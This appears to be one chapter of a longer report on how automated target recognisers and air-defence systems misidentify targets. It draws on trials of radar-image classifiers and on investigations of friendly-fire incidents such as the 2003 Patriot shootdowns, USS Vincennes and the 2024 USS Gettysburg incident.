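| Simulated, with the same kind of noise | 94% | 88% and 97% |
| Simulated, without noise | 94% | 73% and almost 100% |
| Real, at 13.5 to 17.5 degrees | 79% | 70% and 87% |
| Real, at about 30 degrees | 54% | 11% and 96% |

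The bottom row comes from only 114 images of two vehicle types, so the average is rough, but the networks' results still differ widely. Two of them got 81% and 82% right on the real images used for tuning, yet at 30 degrees one got 68% and the other 45%. A manufacturer that tested only at the usual angles would have had no reason to choose the network that did better at 30 degrees.

Chen and colleagues' network, trained on real images, lost only three points at 30 degrees. The networks and test sets differ too much for a strict comparison, but training on simulated images and testing at a steeper angle together seem to reduce accuracy far more than the steeper angle alone.

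### Warm months, a new camera and snow

Infrared images change with the weather even if the camera never moves. *Seasons in Drift* (Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, 2021) tested object detectors on thermal video of one location, recorded over eight months. Performance depended most on temperature, humidity, the time of day and how busy the scene was. The video came from a surveillance camera recording ordinary activity, not from a weapon, but the same changes in background heat affect a weapon's infrared sensor.

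In December 2021, Defense One reported that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, had described an experimental recogniser trained to find a single surface-to-surface missile in images taken at a slant. The Air Force then gave it images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. By Simpson's estimate, the software was correct about 25% of the time but reported about 90% confidence. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The figures are round numbers from a talk, and it is unclear which change mattered most because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together.

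The false confidence may be worse than the low accuracy, because a rule for when to attack is only as good as the probability put into it. If an army considers a false attack four times as bad as a miss, then under the rule in the previous section it should attack when the chance of a real target is above 80%. A reported chance of 90% meets that threshold. But if the true chance is 25%, and a miss counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.75 × 4, or 3, from attacking and 0.25 from holding fire. The army would apply its rule correctly and still choose the option with twelve times the expected harm.

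In February 2024 Bloomberg published figures for Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses recognition software to pick out objects in drone and satellite images for human analysts. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% for Maven in snow. Snow hides tracks, covers a vehicle's outline and changes its contrast with the ground, so a drop is unsurprising. Bloomberg gave no comparable figure for soldiers looking at snowy images, or for how often the software marked something else as a tank.

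Despite these figures, the Pentagon raised the spending limit on its main Maven contract to about $1.3 billion in May 2025. The percentages describe software from early 2024, and image recognition has improved a great deal since then. A person also checks Maven's suggestions, but no one can do this for an attack drone that has lost its video link.

### Software that flags unfamiliar inputs

A recogniser that can't be accurate in all conditions could at least raise an alert when conditions are unfamiliar. Rainey and colleagues tested a leading method of this kind on four of their networks. For each image, the network's last hidden layer produces 256 numbers, which work like coordinates, so images that the network treats as similar lie close together. The software measures the distance from each familiar image to its nearest neighbour, then sets a limit that only 1% of familiar images exceed.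 It flags any new image that is further than this limit from every familiar image.

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without noise | 48% to 92% | 91% to 99% |
| Real, at 13.5 to 17.5 degrees | 16% to 32% | 69% to 87% |
| Real, at about 30 degrees | 82% to 96% | 26% to 81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | No correct answer exists |
| Random noise | 100% | No correct answer exists |

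The method flagged every photograph and every square of pure noise, but it was a poor predictor of whether the network could recognise a vehicle. It flagged many of the noise-free simulations, which the networks classified almost perfectly, and far fewer of the real images, on which they made more mistakes. At 30 degrees, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate.

A flag does carry some information about a single image. The best of the four networks misclassified 172 real images at the usual angles. The software flagged 96 of those, but also 336 of the 1,173 images that the network had classified correctly. An army that held fire at every flag would avoid more than half of the mistakes and give up 29% of the correct identifications. That could be worthwhile where a wrong attack would do great harm. But the network's mistakes were confusions between military vehicles,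 so the experiment doesn't show how many civilian vehicles the flags would save.

The test included no new type of vehicle. A photograph of a small object looks nothing like a radar image, and a weapon is unlikely to encounter one. A tracked excavator in a field is a much more realistic problem, and the method would probably do worse on it, because training teaches a network to discard features that don't help separate its own classes. If length and tracks are enough to distinguish a tank from the other nine vehicles, the network may ignore the digging arm and group the excavator with the tanks. The software would then measure a short distance between the excavator and the tanks and raise no flag, because it uses the same 256 numbers as the classifier.

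Hodge and colleagues point out that these methods can also miss a network's errors on objects that were in its training data. For example, engineers might choose the settings that give the best overall score, and those settings might leave the network unable to recognize one traffic sign. Because the sign was in the training data, a detector of unfamiliar inputs may not flag it.

### From the range to the battlefield

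Controlled trials are a good way to expose failures. One operational trial was enough to show that SADARM could not be called effective. Experiments that change one thing at a time can also identify causes. Rainey and colleagues could attribute the rise in accuracy from near chance to more than 70% to the added noise because they had changed little else.

Showing that a weapon is safe around civilian objects takes far more trials. By the rule of three from the previous section, even 59 drops beside civilian vehicles without a false attack would still be consistent with a false alarm probability of up to about 5%. In the earlier example, where one object in a hundred is a target, the probability had to be about one in 2,600. Showing that would take about 7,700 drops without a false attack, which is more than anyone will carry out.

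Testers could measure false alarms at lower cost by flying a seeker over ordinary traffic without releasing a bomb, and recording what it would have attacked. During development of the Small Diameter Bomb II, an aircraft carried the seeker in this way on more than 2,260 runs at targets over varied terrain. If 2,260 different civilian vehicles produced no false alarm, the probability of a false alarm per vehicle would be below about one in 750, with 95% confidence. That falls short of one in 2,600, but is much better than anything a few dozen drops can establish. Vehicles on one road are not independent samples, so the flights would have to cover many places and seasons.

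Simulation could fill more of the gaps left by trials. Delaney and Williams describe how test flights of the American AMRAAM air-to-air missile fell from nearly 100 a year in its early days to fewer than 10 as simulation replaced them. They considered this natural for a mature weapon but worried about cutting flights too far, because only flights can show whether the simulation is right. A missile's path is also easier to simulate than the appearance of an unfamiliar vehicle in a muddy field. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a news report on a GAO study of modelling and virtual testing, says officials struggled even to get timely data on a new training aircraft.

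No trial can establish what mix of objects will be on a particular road. An enemy can also change that mix by parking among civilian vehicles, or by building decoys after learning which signature the sensor is set to detect.

The weapon itself may also change after its trial. The makers of the Small Diameter Bomb II put fixes for most of the failures from the 59 drops into the next software release, so crews would carry a version those drops had not tested.

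## Accident investigations: Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot's trials could not show how its batteries would respond to friendly aircraft in crowded airspace. After the invasion of Iraq began in March 2003, coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in a month over about 60 Patriot batteries. The batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. The investigations that followed provide some of the most detailed public evidence of how a target profile fails in war.

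### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Late on 22 March, two RAF Tornado bombers were returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It was already 2:48 a.m. on 23 March local time, so accounts give either date. The second aircraft, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died instantly.

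According to the UK Ministry of Defence summary, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed the symbol for one heading directly towards the battery. The crew sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. They then fired in self-defence, which their rules of engagement allowed against anti-radiation missiles.

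The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying missiles, which covered threats worldwide, should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. A US Central Command spokesperson's list of what Iraq fired supports this conclusion. The list, published in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, consists of two types of ballistic missile, some rockets and one cruise missile. It has no anti-radiation missiles, so if it is complete, every target that Patriot classified as one during the war was a false alarm.

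The Tornado could have identified itself in two ways. Mode 4 is the encrypted form of IFF, and Mode 1 is a simpler unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, so the board concluded that the fault was in the aircraft. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. On the way home, the navigator checked the IFF switches, which were set correctly. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning.

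The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. Its importance is uncertain because, if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft could not have replied in Mode 1 either.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no data link to show them the wider air picture. The board thought the missing equipment had probably made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes, and that a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

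The board said the crew had about one minute to decide. It judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But it is hard to ask people to wait when they believe a missile is about to hit them. The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

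*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the crew far less time to decide, under 10 seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the people who use it.) The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time from first detection and the time from the missile symbol's appearance, but neither source explains its figure. The difference affects how much the crew could have done. In a minute, a jet flying at 450 knots covers about 14 kilometres, and there is time for its course to change visibly and perhaps for a short radio call. In 10 seconds it covers 2.3 kilometres, and the crew can do little more than accept or reject the symbol.

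The British and American investigators shared their evidence but emphasised different causes. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board accepted that the transponder had failed and that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but it also listed the criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the missing communications as causes. It added that the planners who set the return procedures hadn't allowed for where the Patriot batteries were.

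### The F/A-18 near Karbala

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 fighters were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of what followed. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified its command centre, which also classified the jet as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

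Hawley's later account differs. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April the officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

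According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the Patriot crew fired a PAC-3 at it. The PAC-3, Patriot's newer interceptor, turns on its own seeker as it nears the target, and this one detected the F/A-18 where the missile should have been. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had fired on an aircraft.

The two versions differ on whether anyone meant to fire, but a false track would help explain something missing from Central Command's version. The Post notes that the official summary doesn't explain how operators confused a jet with a much faster missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". An aircraft could therefore cause a missile track to appear even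 if it wasn't flying like a missile.

If interference between the radars created the track, both batteries made the same error for the same reason. The operators treated the second battery's report as independent evidence, but it may have added almost no new information.

The standby rule was a sensible precaution, but it turned an order to prepare into an order to fire when, and only when, a battery was in automatic mode. The officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

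### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot's equipment warned him that a radar was targeting him. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it. According to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter with the battery, saw a white flash, and the people around him thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire. Nobody was hurt.

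*Machine Failing* says the pilot destroyed the battery, but it quotes another pilot who mentions only a lost radar. That pilot complained that aircrews had no idea where the Patriots were and that the batteries were "locking us up on a regular basis".

Here the pilot relied on a signature, the warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. A radar usually locks on to an aircraft to guide a missile at it, so in most wars the warning is good evidence of an enemy. Over Iraq, friendly batteries often set off the same warning, which made it much weaker evidence.

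The public accounts don't establish why the Patriot radar locked on. Misclassification is plausible because CBS-11 News (2004), Riggs's station, reported evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot screens as incoming missiles.

### Two in eleven, or three in twelve

Hawley's 2007 report counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly jets. The Army considered this 18% friendly-fire rate unacceptable. *Machine Failing* also includes the F-16 incident, which brings the count to three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%.

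Defense Science Board (2005), the published summary of a classified review of Patriot's performance, also refers to three fratricide incidents, but describes the third as an American aircraft firing on a Patriot battery. CBS News reported in April 2003 that the F/A-18 incident would be the third known time a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy. That count is fair if the Patriot's lock-on to the F-16 was an identification failure, but it is a poor basis for calculating a share of engagements because the Patriot never fired at the F-16. If that lock-on counts as an engagement, the other lock-ons that pilots complained about should count too, and nobody has published how many there were.

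The 18% figure is also unreliable. If the 11 engagements are treated as a random sample, they are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%. The rate also depends on how many real missiles the batteries chose to engage. They let six Iraqi missiles pass because of where the missiles were going to land. If they had fired at those too, the rate would have dropped to 12%, although the same three airmen would have died.

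### What the American reviews found

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. It had no assigned role against aircraft. The board's explanation for the shootdowns starts with the volume of friendly air traffic. There were some 41,000 friendly flights, or more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. With 60 batteries operating, there were potentially millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

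The false alarm arithmetic from earlier applies here. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a low rate, one in 20,500, but with only nine real missiles to engage, those two mistakes made up 18% of engagements. For 95% of engagements to be correct, the batteries could have made no more than one mistake in about 87,000 flights. Many flights never came near a Patriot, so the risk to those that did was higher than one in 20,500.

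The board named three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Air defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's mostly automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control and safe return corridors for aircraft.

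The Army Research Laboratory became involved in 2004, after Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues read the boards' documents, interviewed experts and watched crews train. They traced the accidents to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether operators could do it. A series of operational tests had shown that the computer misclassified tracks, but software upgrades didn't fully correct the problem and crew training didn't account for it.

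According to Hawley, Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had made the Army trust the system more. The Army's own board criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

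Hawley had a stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper. A member of the investigating team later said the paper had predicted everything that happened. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusions.

### Sorting the causes

The investigators didn't use the four explanations introduced at the start, but most of their findings fit one of them.

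| Cause | Incident | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Missile criteria drawn from weapons worldwide | Tornado | Specification error |
| No Mode 4 reply from the aircraft | Tornado | Input fault |
| Mode 1 codes not loaded | Tornado | Input fault |
| No data link, so no wider air picture | Tornado | Input fault |
| Return procedures that ignored the batteries' positions | Tornado | Operator error, by planners |
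| Rules of engagement that didn't protect a misclassified aircraft | Tornado | Operator error, by commanders |
| Training to fire early and trust the computer | Tornado and F/A-18 | Operator error, by trainers and commanders |
| Automation suited to mass missile attack, used among friendly flights | Tornado and F/A-18 | Distribution shift |
| False missile track from radar interference | F/A-18 | Input fault |
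| Launchers made ready while batteries were in automatic mode | F/A-18 | Operator error, made easier by the standby rule |
| Seeker that accepted a jet in place of a ballistic missile | F/A-18 | Specification error |
| Lock-on taken as a sign of an enemy radar | F-16 | Distribution shift |
| Pilots without the Patriots' positions | F-16 | Input fault |

Specification error seems the better label for the worldwide criteria, because friendly jets descend towards air bases and transponders fail in every theatre, and tests had exposed the misclassification before the war. The criteria could also count as distribution shift, since a system that might go anywhere needs a broad list of threats, and the list arguably became too broad only in Iraq.

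The missing Mode 4 reply was an input fault, but the profile was also flawed. Many exercises had already shown that friendly aircraft often did not reply, and a profile that relies on an unreliable input needs another safeguard for when that input fails.

The entry for the seeker is the least certain. Its only source is Hawley's account, and a seeker built to hit ballistic missiles may never have been required to reject aircraft.

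No entry blames the crew that fired on the Tornado, and both investigations found that the crew had followed its rules. The term "operator error" fits that accident only if "operator" includes the people who wrote the rules, planned the routes and designed the training.

### An accident without a single cause

In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, McCarthy (2013) analyses the loss of the Tornado using a method developed by his supervisor, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, rather than searching for a component to blame. Traditional investigations trace a chain of events back to a broken part or a person who made a mistake. Leveson argues that this approach misses accidents in which every part works but the parts interact badly, and that it tends to stop at the operator without examining why the operator's decision seemed right at the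 time.

Her method treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the constraints that should have held, such as "friendly aircraft must be properly identified as friendly", and asks at each level of command who was supposed to enforce them and why they didn't. McCarthy works upwards from the battery and the aircraft through the battalion, the air wing and the land and air commands to the combined headquarters in Qatar, and finds failures at every level. The air wing, for example, checked only one IFF mode before take-off. The land and air commands had liaison officers with each other, but the approach procedures didn't account for the batteries.

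The most useful finding is that the missing data link weakened several safeguards at once: the Mode 1 codes, the wider air picture and the chance to narrow the missile criteria. Battalions normally use the link to send batteries their IFF codes, identifications from other sensors and information about local threats. In Kuwait, these nominally separate safeguards all depended on one shipment of equipment. Commanders knowingly let the battery operate without it because nearby troops needed protection from missiles.

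McCarthy adds, without citing a source, that the battalion could have sent narrower criteria by voice for the crew to enter by hand. If so, the battalion was partly responsible for the failure to adapt the profile to Iraq. He worked mainly from the two published summaries, which limited what he could find out about why people acted as they did. He also describes the Tornado as diving rapidly towards the runway, but the British summary mentions only the start of a descent.

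McCarthy's thesis also names some causes, calling the misclassification and the failure to identify the Tornado as friendly each "directly responsible for the accident". This is compatible with his main argument, because each of these failures had several causes of its own. It also suggests that sorting causes by kind is still worthwhile, since rewriting the criteria and repairing the transponder are jobs for different people. The systems analysis shows more clearly why doing only one of those jobs would leave the next crew at risk.

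Hawley goes further and calls such accidents "normal", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, fast-moving systems make inevitable. *Machine Failing* accepts this only for the F/A-18, where the interaction between radars was hard to foresee. Ghost tracks played no part in the other two incidents, and pilots and operators already knew about most of Patriot's identification problems. The paper blames a development process in which contractors settled the design early and soldiers tested it when changes had become too expensive. The record of earlier tests supports this for the Tornado, since testers had foreseen the accident and it was therefore not inevitable.

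### What changed afterwards

The first changes came during the war. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, so they needed specific permission for every engagement. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that commanders also barred fully automatic launcher modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. Patriot didn't fire again in that campaign, so the lack of further shootdowns doesn't show that its classification had improved. Hawley objects that the restriction was impractical against ballistic missiles and effectively removed Patriot from combat. Similar limits were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

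The British recommended that every aircraft and a control authority exchange an IFF challenge and reply after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the IFF could fail. By May 2004 they were making these changes.

The Army's main response was a software release called Post-Deployment Build 6, which entered operational testing in 2006. The test also included a new battalion-level coordination centre, so that engagement decisions would no longer rest with two people in a van. In his 2007 report, Hawley wrote that simulated fratricides, and the dropped or wrongly matched tracks that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". He also found that the test unit had not been trained well enough, which makes it hard to tell software faults from a lack of skill. The request to release the software mostly left out these human problems.

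In 2013 DOT&E found Patriot's next major build better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others. Training was still inadequate for complex engagements, and the Army had made this worse by transferring many experienced operators out of the test unit before the test. DOT&E criticized training again in 2017, after testing Build 8. A year later it found Build 8's effectiveness comparable to or better than Build 7's, but reported new problems in how operators and the system worked together.

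Crews now train on incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach them to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved on before becoming truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

A newer command network, IBCS, makes single batteries less isolated by combining tracks from Patriot and other sensors. Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* reports that it has reached full-rate production and that Poland already uses it. A shared picture would probably have helped the crew in Kuwait, who had almost none. It would help less in a case like the one near Karbala, where the batteries and their command centre were already sharing a false track.

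## Accident investigations: aircraft misidentified by crews, 1988 to 2026

The crew that shot down the Tornado over Kuwait accepted a wrong label from Patriot's computer. The usual remedy for such errors is to have a person confirm or correct the identity the machine suggests. Six other incidents between 1988 and 2026 test that remedy. In the four that investigators have explained, a person made or confirmed the wrong identification while better evidence was available.

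### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire after his crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The ship's Aegis system did not launch the missiles automatically under a doctrine statement.

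Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, had the ship's data tapes. They recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and answering IFF challenges with a civilian code. The radar and the computer had measured the flight correctly, and the errors arose when crew members queried the system and reported the results.

The F-14 label came from a military IFF reply. An operator had set his equipment to listen for replies from the area around Bandar Abbas and did not adjust it as the airliner flew out of that area. Investigators thought he had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at the airport. He attached a genuine reply to the wrong track, so this was an input fault introduced by a person.

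The reported descent is harder to explain. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small numerical display and compare successive values during a gun battle. Fogarty's investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Some later analysts blame the track numbers instead, which is plausible but unproven. The ships' shared network had given the airliner a new number and reused its old one for an American aircraft far away, so anyone who called up the old number could have read the wrong aircraft's altitude.

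Rogers had other evidence against the F-14 label. His ship detected no emissions from a fighter's radar, and one of his officers called out that the track might be a commercial flight. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and had judged it no threat. Automatically displaying the climb next to the track on the main screen would probably have helped Rogers more than another person's opinion.

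### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The F-15 pilots were enforcing a no-fly zone and expected their aircraft to be the first in it that morning. When their radars detected two slow contacts, they challenged them with two kinds of identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. One got no valid answer because the helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone, which nobody had told their crews to change. The other got a friendly reply on the lead pilot's system for about a second and then nothing, and investigators never fully explained why.

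The pilots then had to identify the helicopters by eye. The lead pilot flew past at several hundred knots and identified them as Hinds, Soviet-made attack helicopters that Iraq flew. His wingman made his own pass and radioed that he had two helicopters in sight. The lead pilot took this as agreement, although the wingman later told investigators that he had been unable to identify them.

Black Hawks normally have nothing like a Hind's stub wings, which carry weapons, but these two had external long-range fuel tanks on short supports that stuck out from each side. The tanks made them look more like Hinds from above and behind. How much this contributed to the misidentification is uncertain, because the pilots also expected hostile aircraft and had only seconds to look. Neither pilot noticed the American flags painted on the helicopters.

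The pilots' recognition training relied heavily on pictures taken from the ground and by most accounts included no Black Hawk fitted with tanks. If so, distribution shift affected the pilots much as it affects a trained network.

The crew of the American radar aircraft supervising the flights had labelled the helicopters as friendly earlier that morning, but the labels lapsed after the helicopters flew out of radar coverage in the mountains. IFF replies from the area reappeared on the crew's screens around the time the F-15 pilots reported their contacts, but no controller warned the pilots that friendly helicopters were there.

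### Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. The unit was using a Tor-M1, a Russian-made missile launcher with radar on the same vehicle.

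Iran's civil aviation authority said in its final report of March 2021 that the crew had moved the launcher and had not realigned it with north. Every direction on the operator's screen was therefore wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner that had just left the airport, and was south-east of the launcher, appeared to be approaching Tehran from the west-south-west. The operator identified it as a threat and tried to report it, but his message did not reach the coordination centre. His procedures required him to hold fire unless he had approval, but he fired twice.

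The misalignment was an input fault and, according to Iran, it started the accident. A rotated launcher gives wrong directions, but the rotation does not affect height, speed or rate of climb. The operator took the airliner for a cruise missile, though these seldom climb steadily through 8,000 feet. Other airliners had taken off from the same airport that morning because the authorities had kept the airspace open.

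The account of the misalignment also comes almost entirely from Iran's government, which had reason to prefer a technical explanation. A Canadian forensic team concluded in June 2021 that the operator had probably made a genuine mistake, but complained that Iran had supplied little evidence for its account. The team held senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that led to the mistake.

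### USS Gettysburg: jets taken for cruise missiles

The best-documented recent case again involves an Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, which in December 2024 was responsible for the air defence of the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On 21 December the carrier group launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, so the crew had good reason to watch for more.

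In the early hours of 22 December, Gettysburg's crew mistook two of the carrier's returning F/A-18s for cruise missiles and fired an SM-2, a long-range interceptor, at each. The Navy released its investigation a year later, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account. The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft. Its crew assumed the missile was chasing a drone until they saw it turn towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. About a minute later, the second missile turned towards another F/A-18. The pilot accelerated, the missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. According to Air Force Times, the cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

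The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship's computer showed the jets as "unknown". Unlike the Patriot crew, the crew in the combat information centre, where a warship's crew directs combat, had no label to start from, and they wrongly concluded that the jets were cruise missiles.

The jets' movement should have raised doubts. The opinion site Liberty Nation reported that the first one was at 17,000 feet and descending at about 300 knots, figures that apparently came from the jet's crew. Anti-ship cruise missiles generally fly much lower and faster. If the reported speed is right, the 500-knot minimum in the Navy's specimen doctrine would have excluded the jet, which people accepted as a target. That doctrine comes from a different type of ship, however, and Gettysburg's own settings are secret.

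### Faults the watch did not know about

Several sources of aircraft identification failed or degraded in the hours before the shots. The table combines reports on the investigation from TWZ, Air Force Times and The Aviationist.

| Source of information | Condition |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF | Intermittent faults: old replies left on the screen, replies that did not appear, and replies not matched to tracks |
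| Link 16, the data link on which aircraft report their own position and identity | Repeated losses over several days, including about three hours on the evening of the strikes |
| The cruiser's main radar | Reduced coverage, until shortly before the shots, while a helicopter landed |
| The radar aircraft overhead | A radar malfunction |
| The plan for the jets' return | Poorly understood on the cruiser, whose crew had not helped to write it |

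The crew had also just changed shifts. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new team did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working.

The crew's ignorance of the IFF faults probably did as much damage as the faults themselves, because a missing reply was weaker evidence of a missile than the crew believed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of every ten aircraft or missiles approaching the ship, nine are friendly jets and one is a missile, which never answers IFF. If the equipment misses replies from only 1% of friendly jets, a contact with no recorded reply has about a 92% chance of being a missile. If it misses replies from half of them, the chance is about 18%. A crew that didn't know the equipment was faulty would still assume the higher figure.

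Under the rule given earlier, a captain who thinks a missile getting through is four times as bad as losing a jet should fire when the chance of a missile exceeds 20%. He would fire at 92% and hold fire at 18%. If he thinks it is ten times as bad, his threshold is about 9%, and he would fire in both cases unless height, speed or a radio call lowered the chance further.

Gettysburg's crew also wrongly believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. A crew that believes this will treat an approaching contact as hostile regardless of IFF. The jets were still in the air partly because commanders had diverted some of them after their strikes to defend the group against drones. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change had surprised him and that he had called his superiors to raise concerns.

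The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the strike group. A joint exercise planned for ten days had shrunk to two because the Navy was short of refuelling ships on the US East Coast. The staff therefore had little practice at getting a large number of aircraft home past a cruiser on alert, the task that went wrong. One strike group official told investigators that two days left no time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

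### Who could have stopped the shots

The group's legal officer was the first on the carrier to notice a problem, seeing blue tracks, which mark friendly aircraft, where others had reported a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the officer supervising the battle for the group's admiral gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, so only a very fast order could have prevented the second launch. TWZ adds that people did call for a ceasefire, but that the cruiser's crew ignored or didn't hear the calls.

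Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigation report's conclusion that sailors across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. They also found a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly enough to stop a superior's mistake.

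The investigators judged Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They also found that he had lost situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that some of the earlier decisions constraining him were beyond his control. The judgement is defensible, because a captain can find out whether his own ship's IFF is working, and the investigators thought he could have understood and reduced the risks. But it does little to explain why so many others failed to correct him. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who endorsed the report, wrote that he too had failed to assess the group's total risk.

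Hodges left the ship in January 2025. TWZ and Air Force Times report that the Navy relieved him, but Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers, described the handover a month later as an ordinary change of command. The published report leaves out names and punishments.

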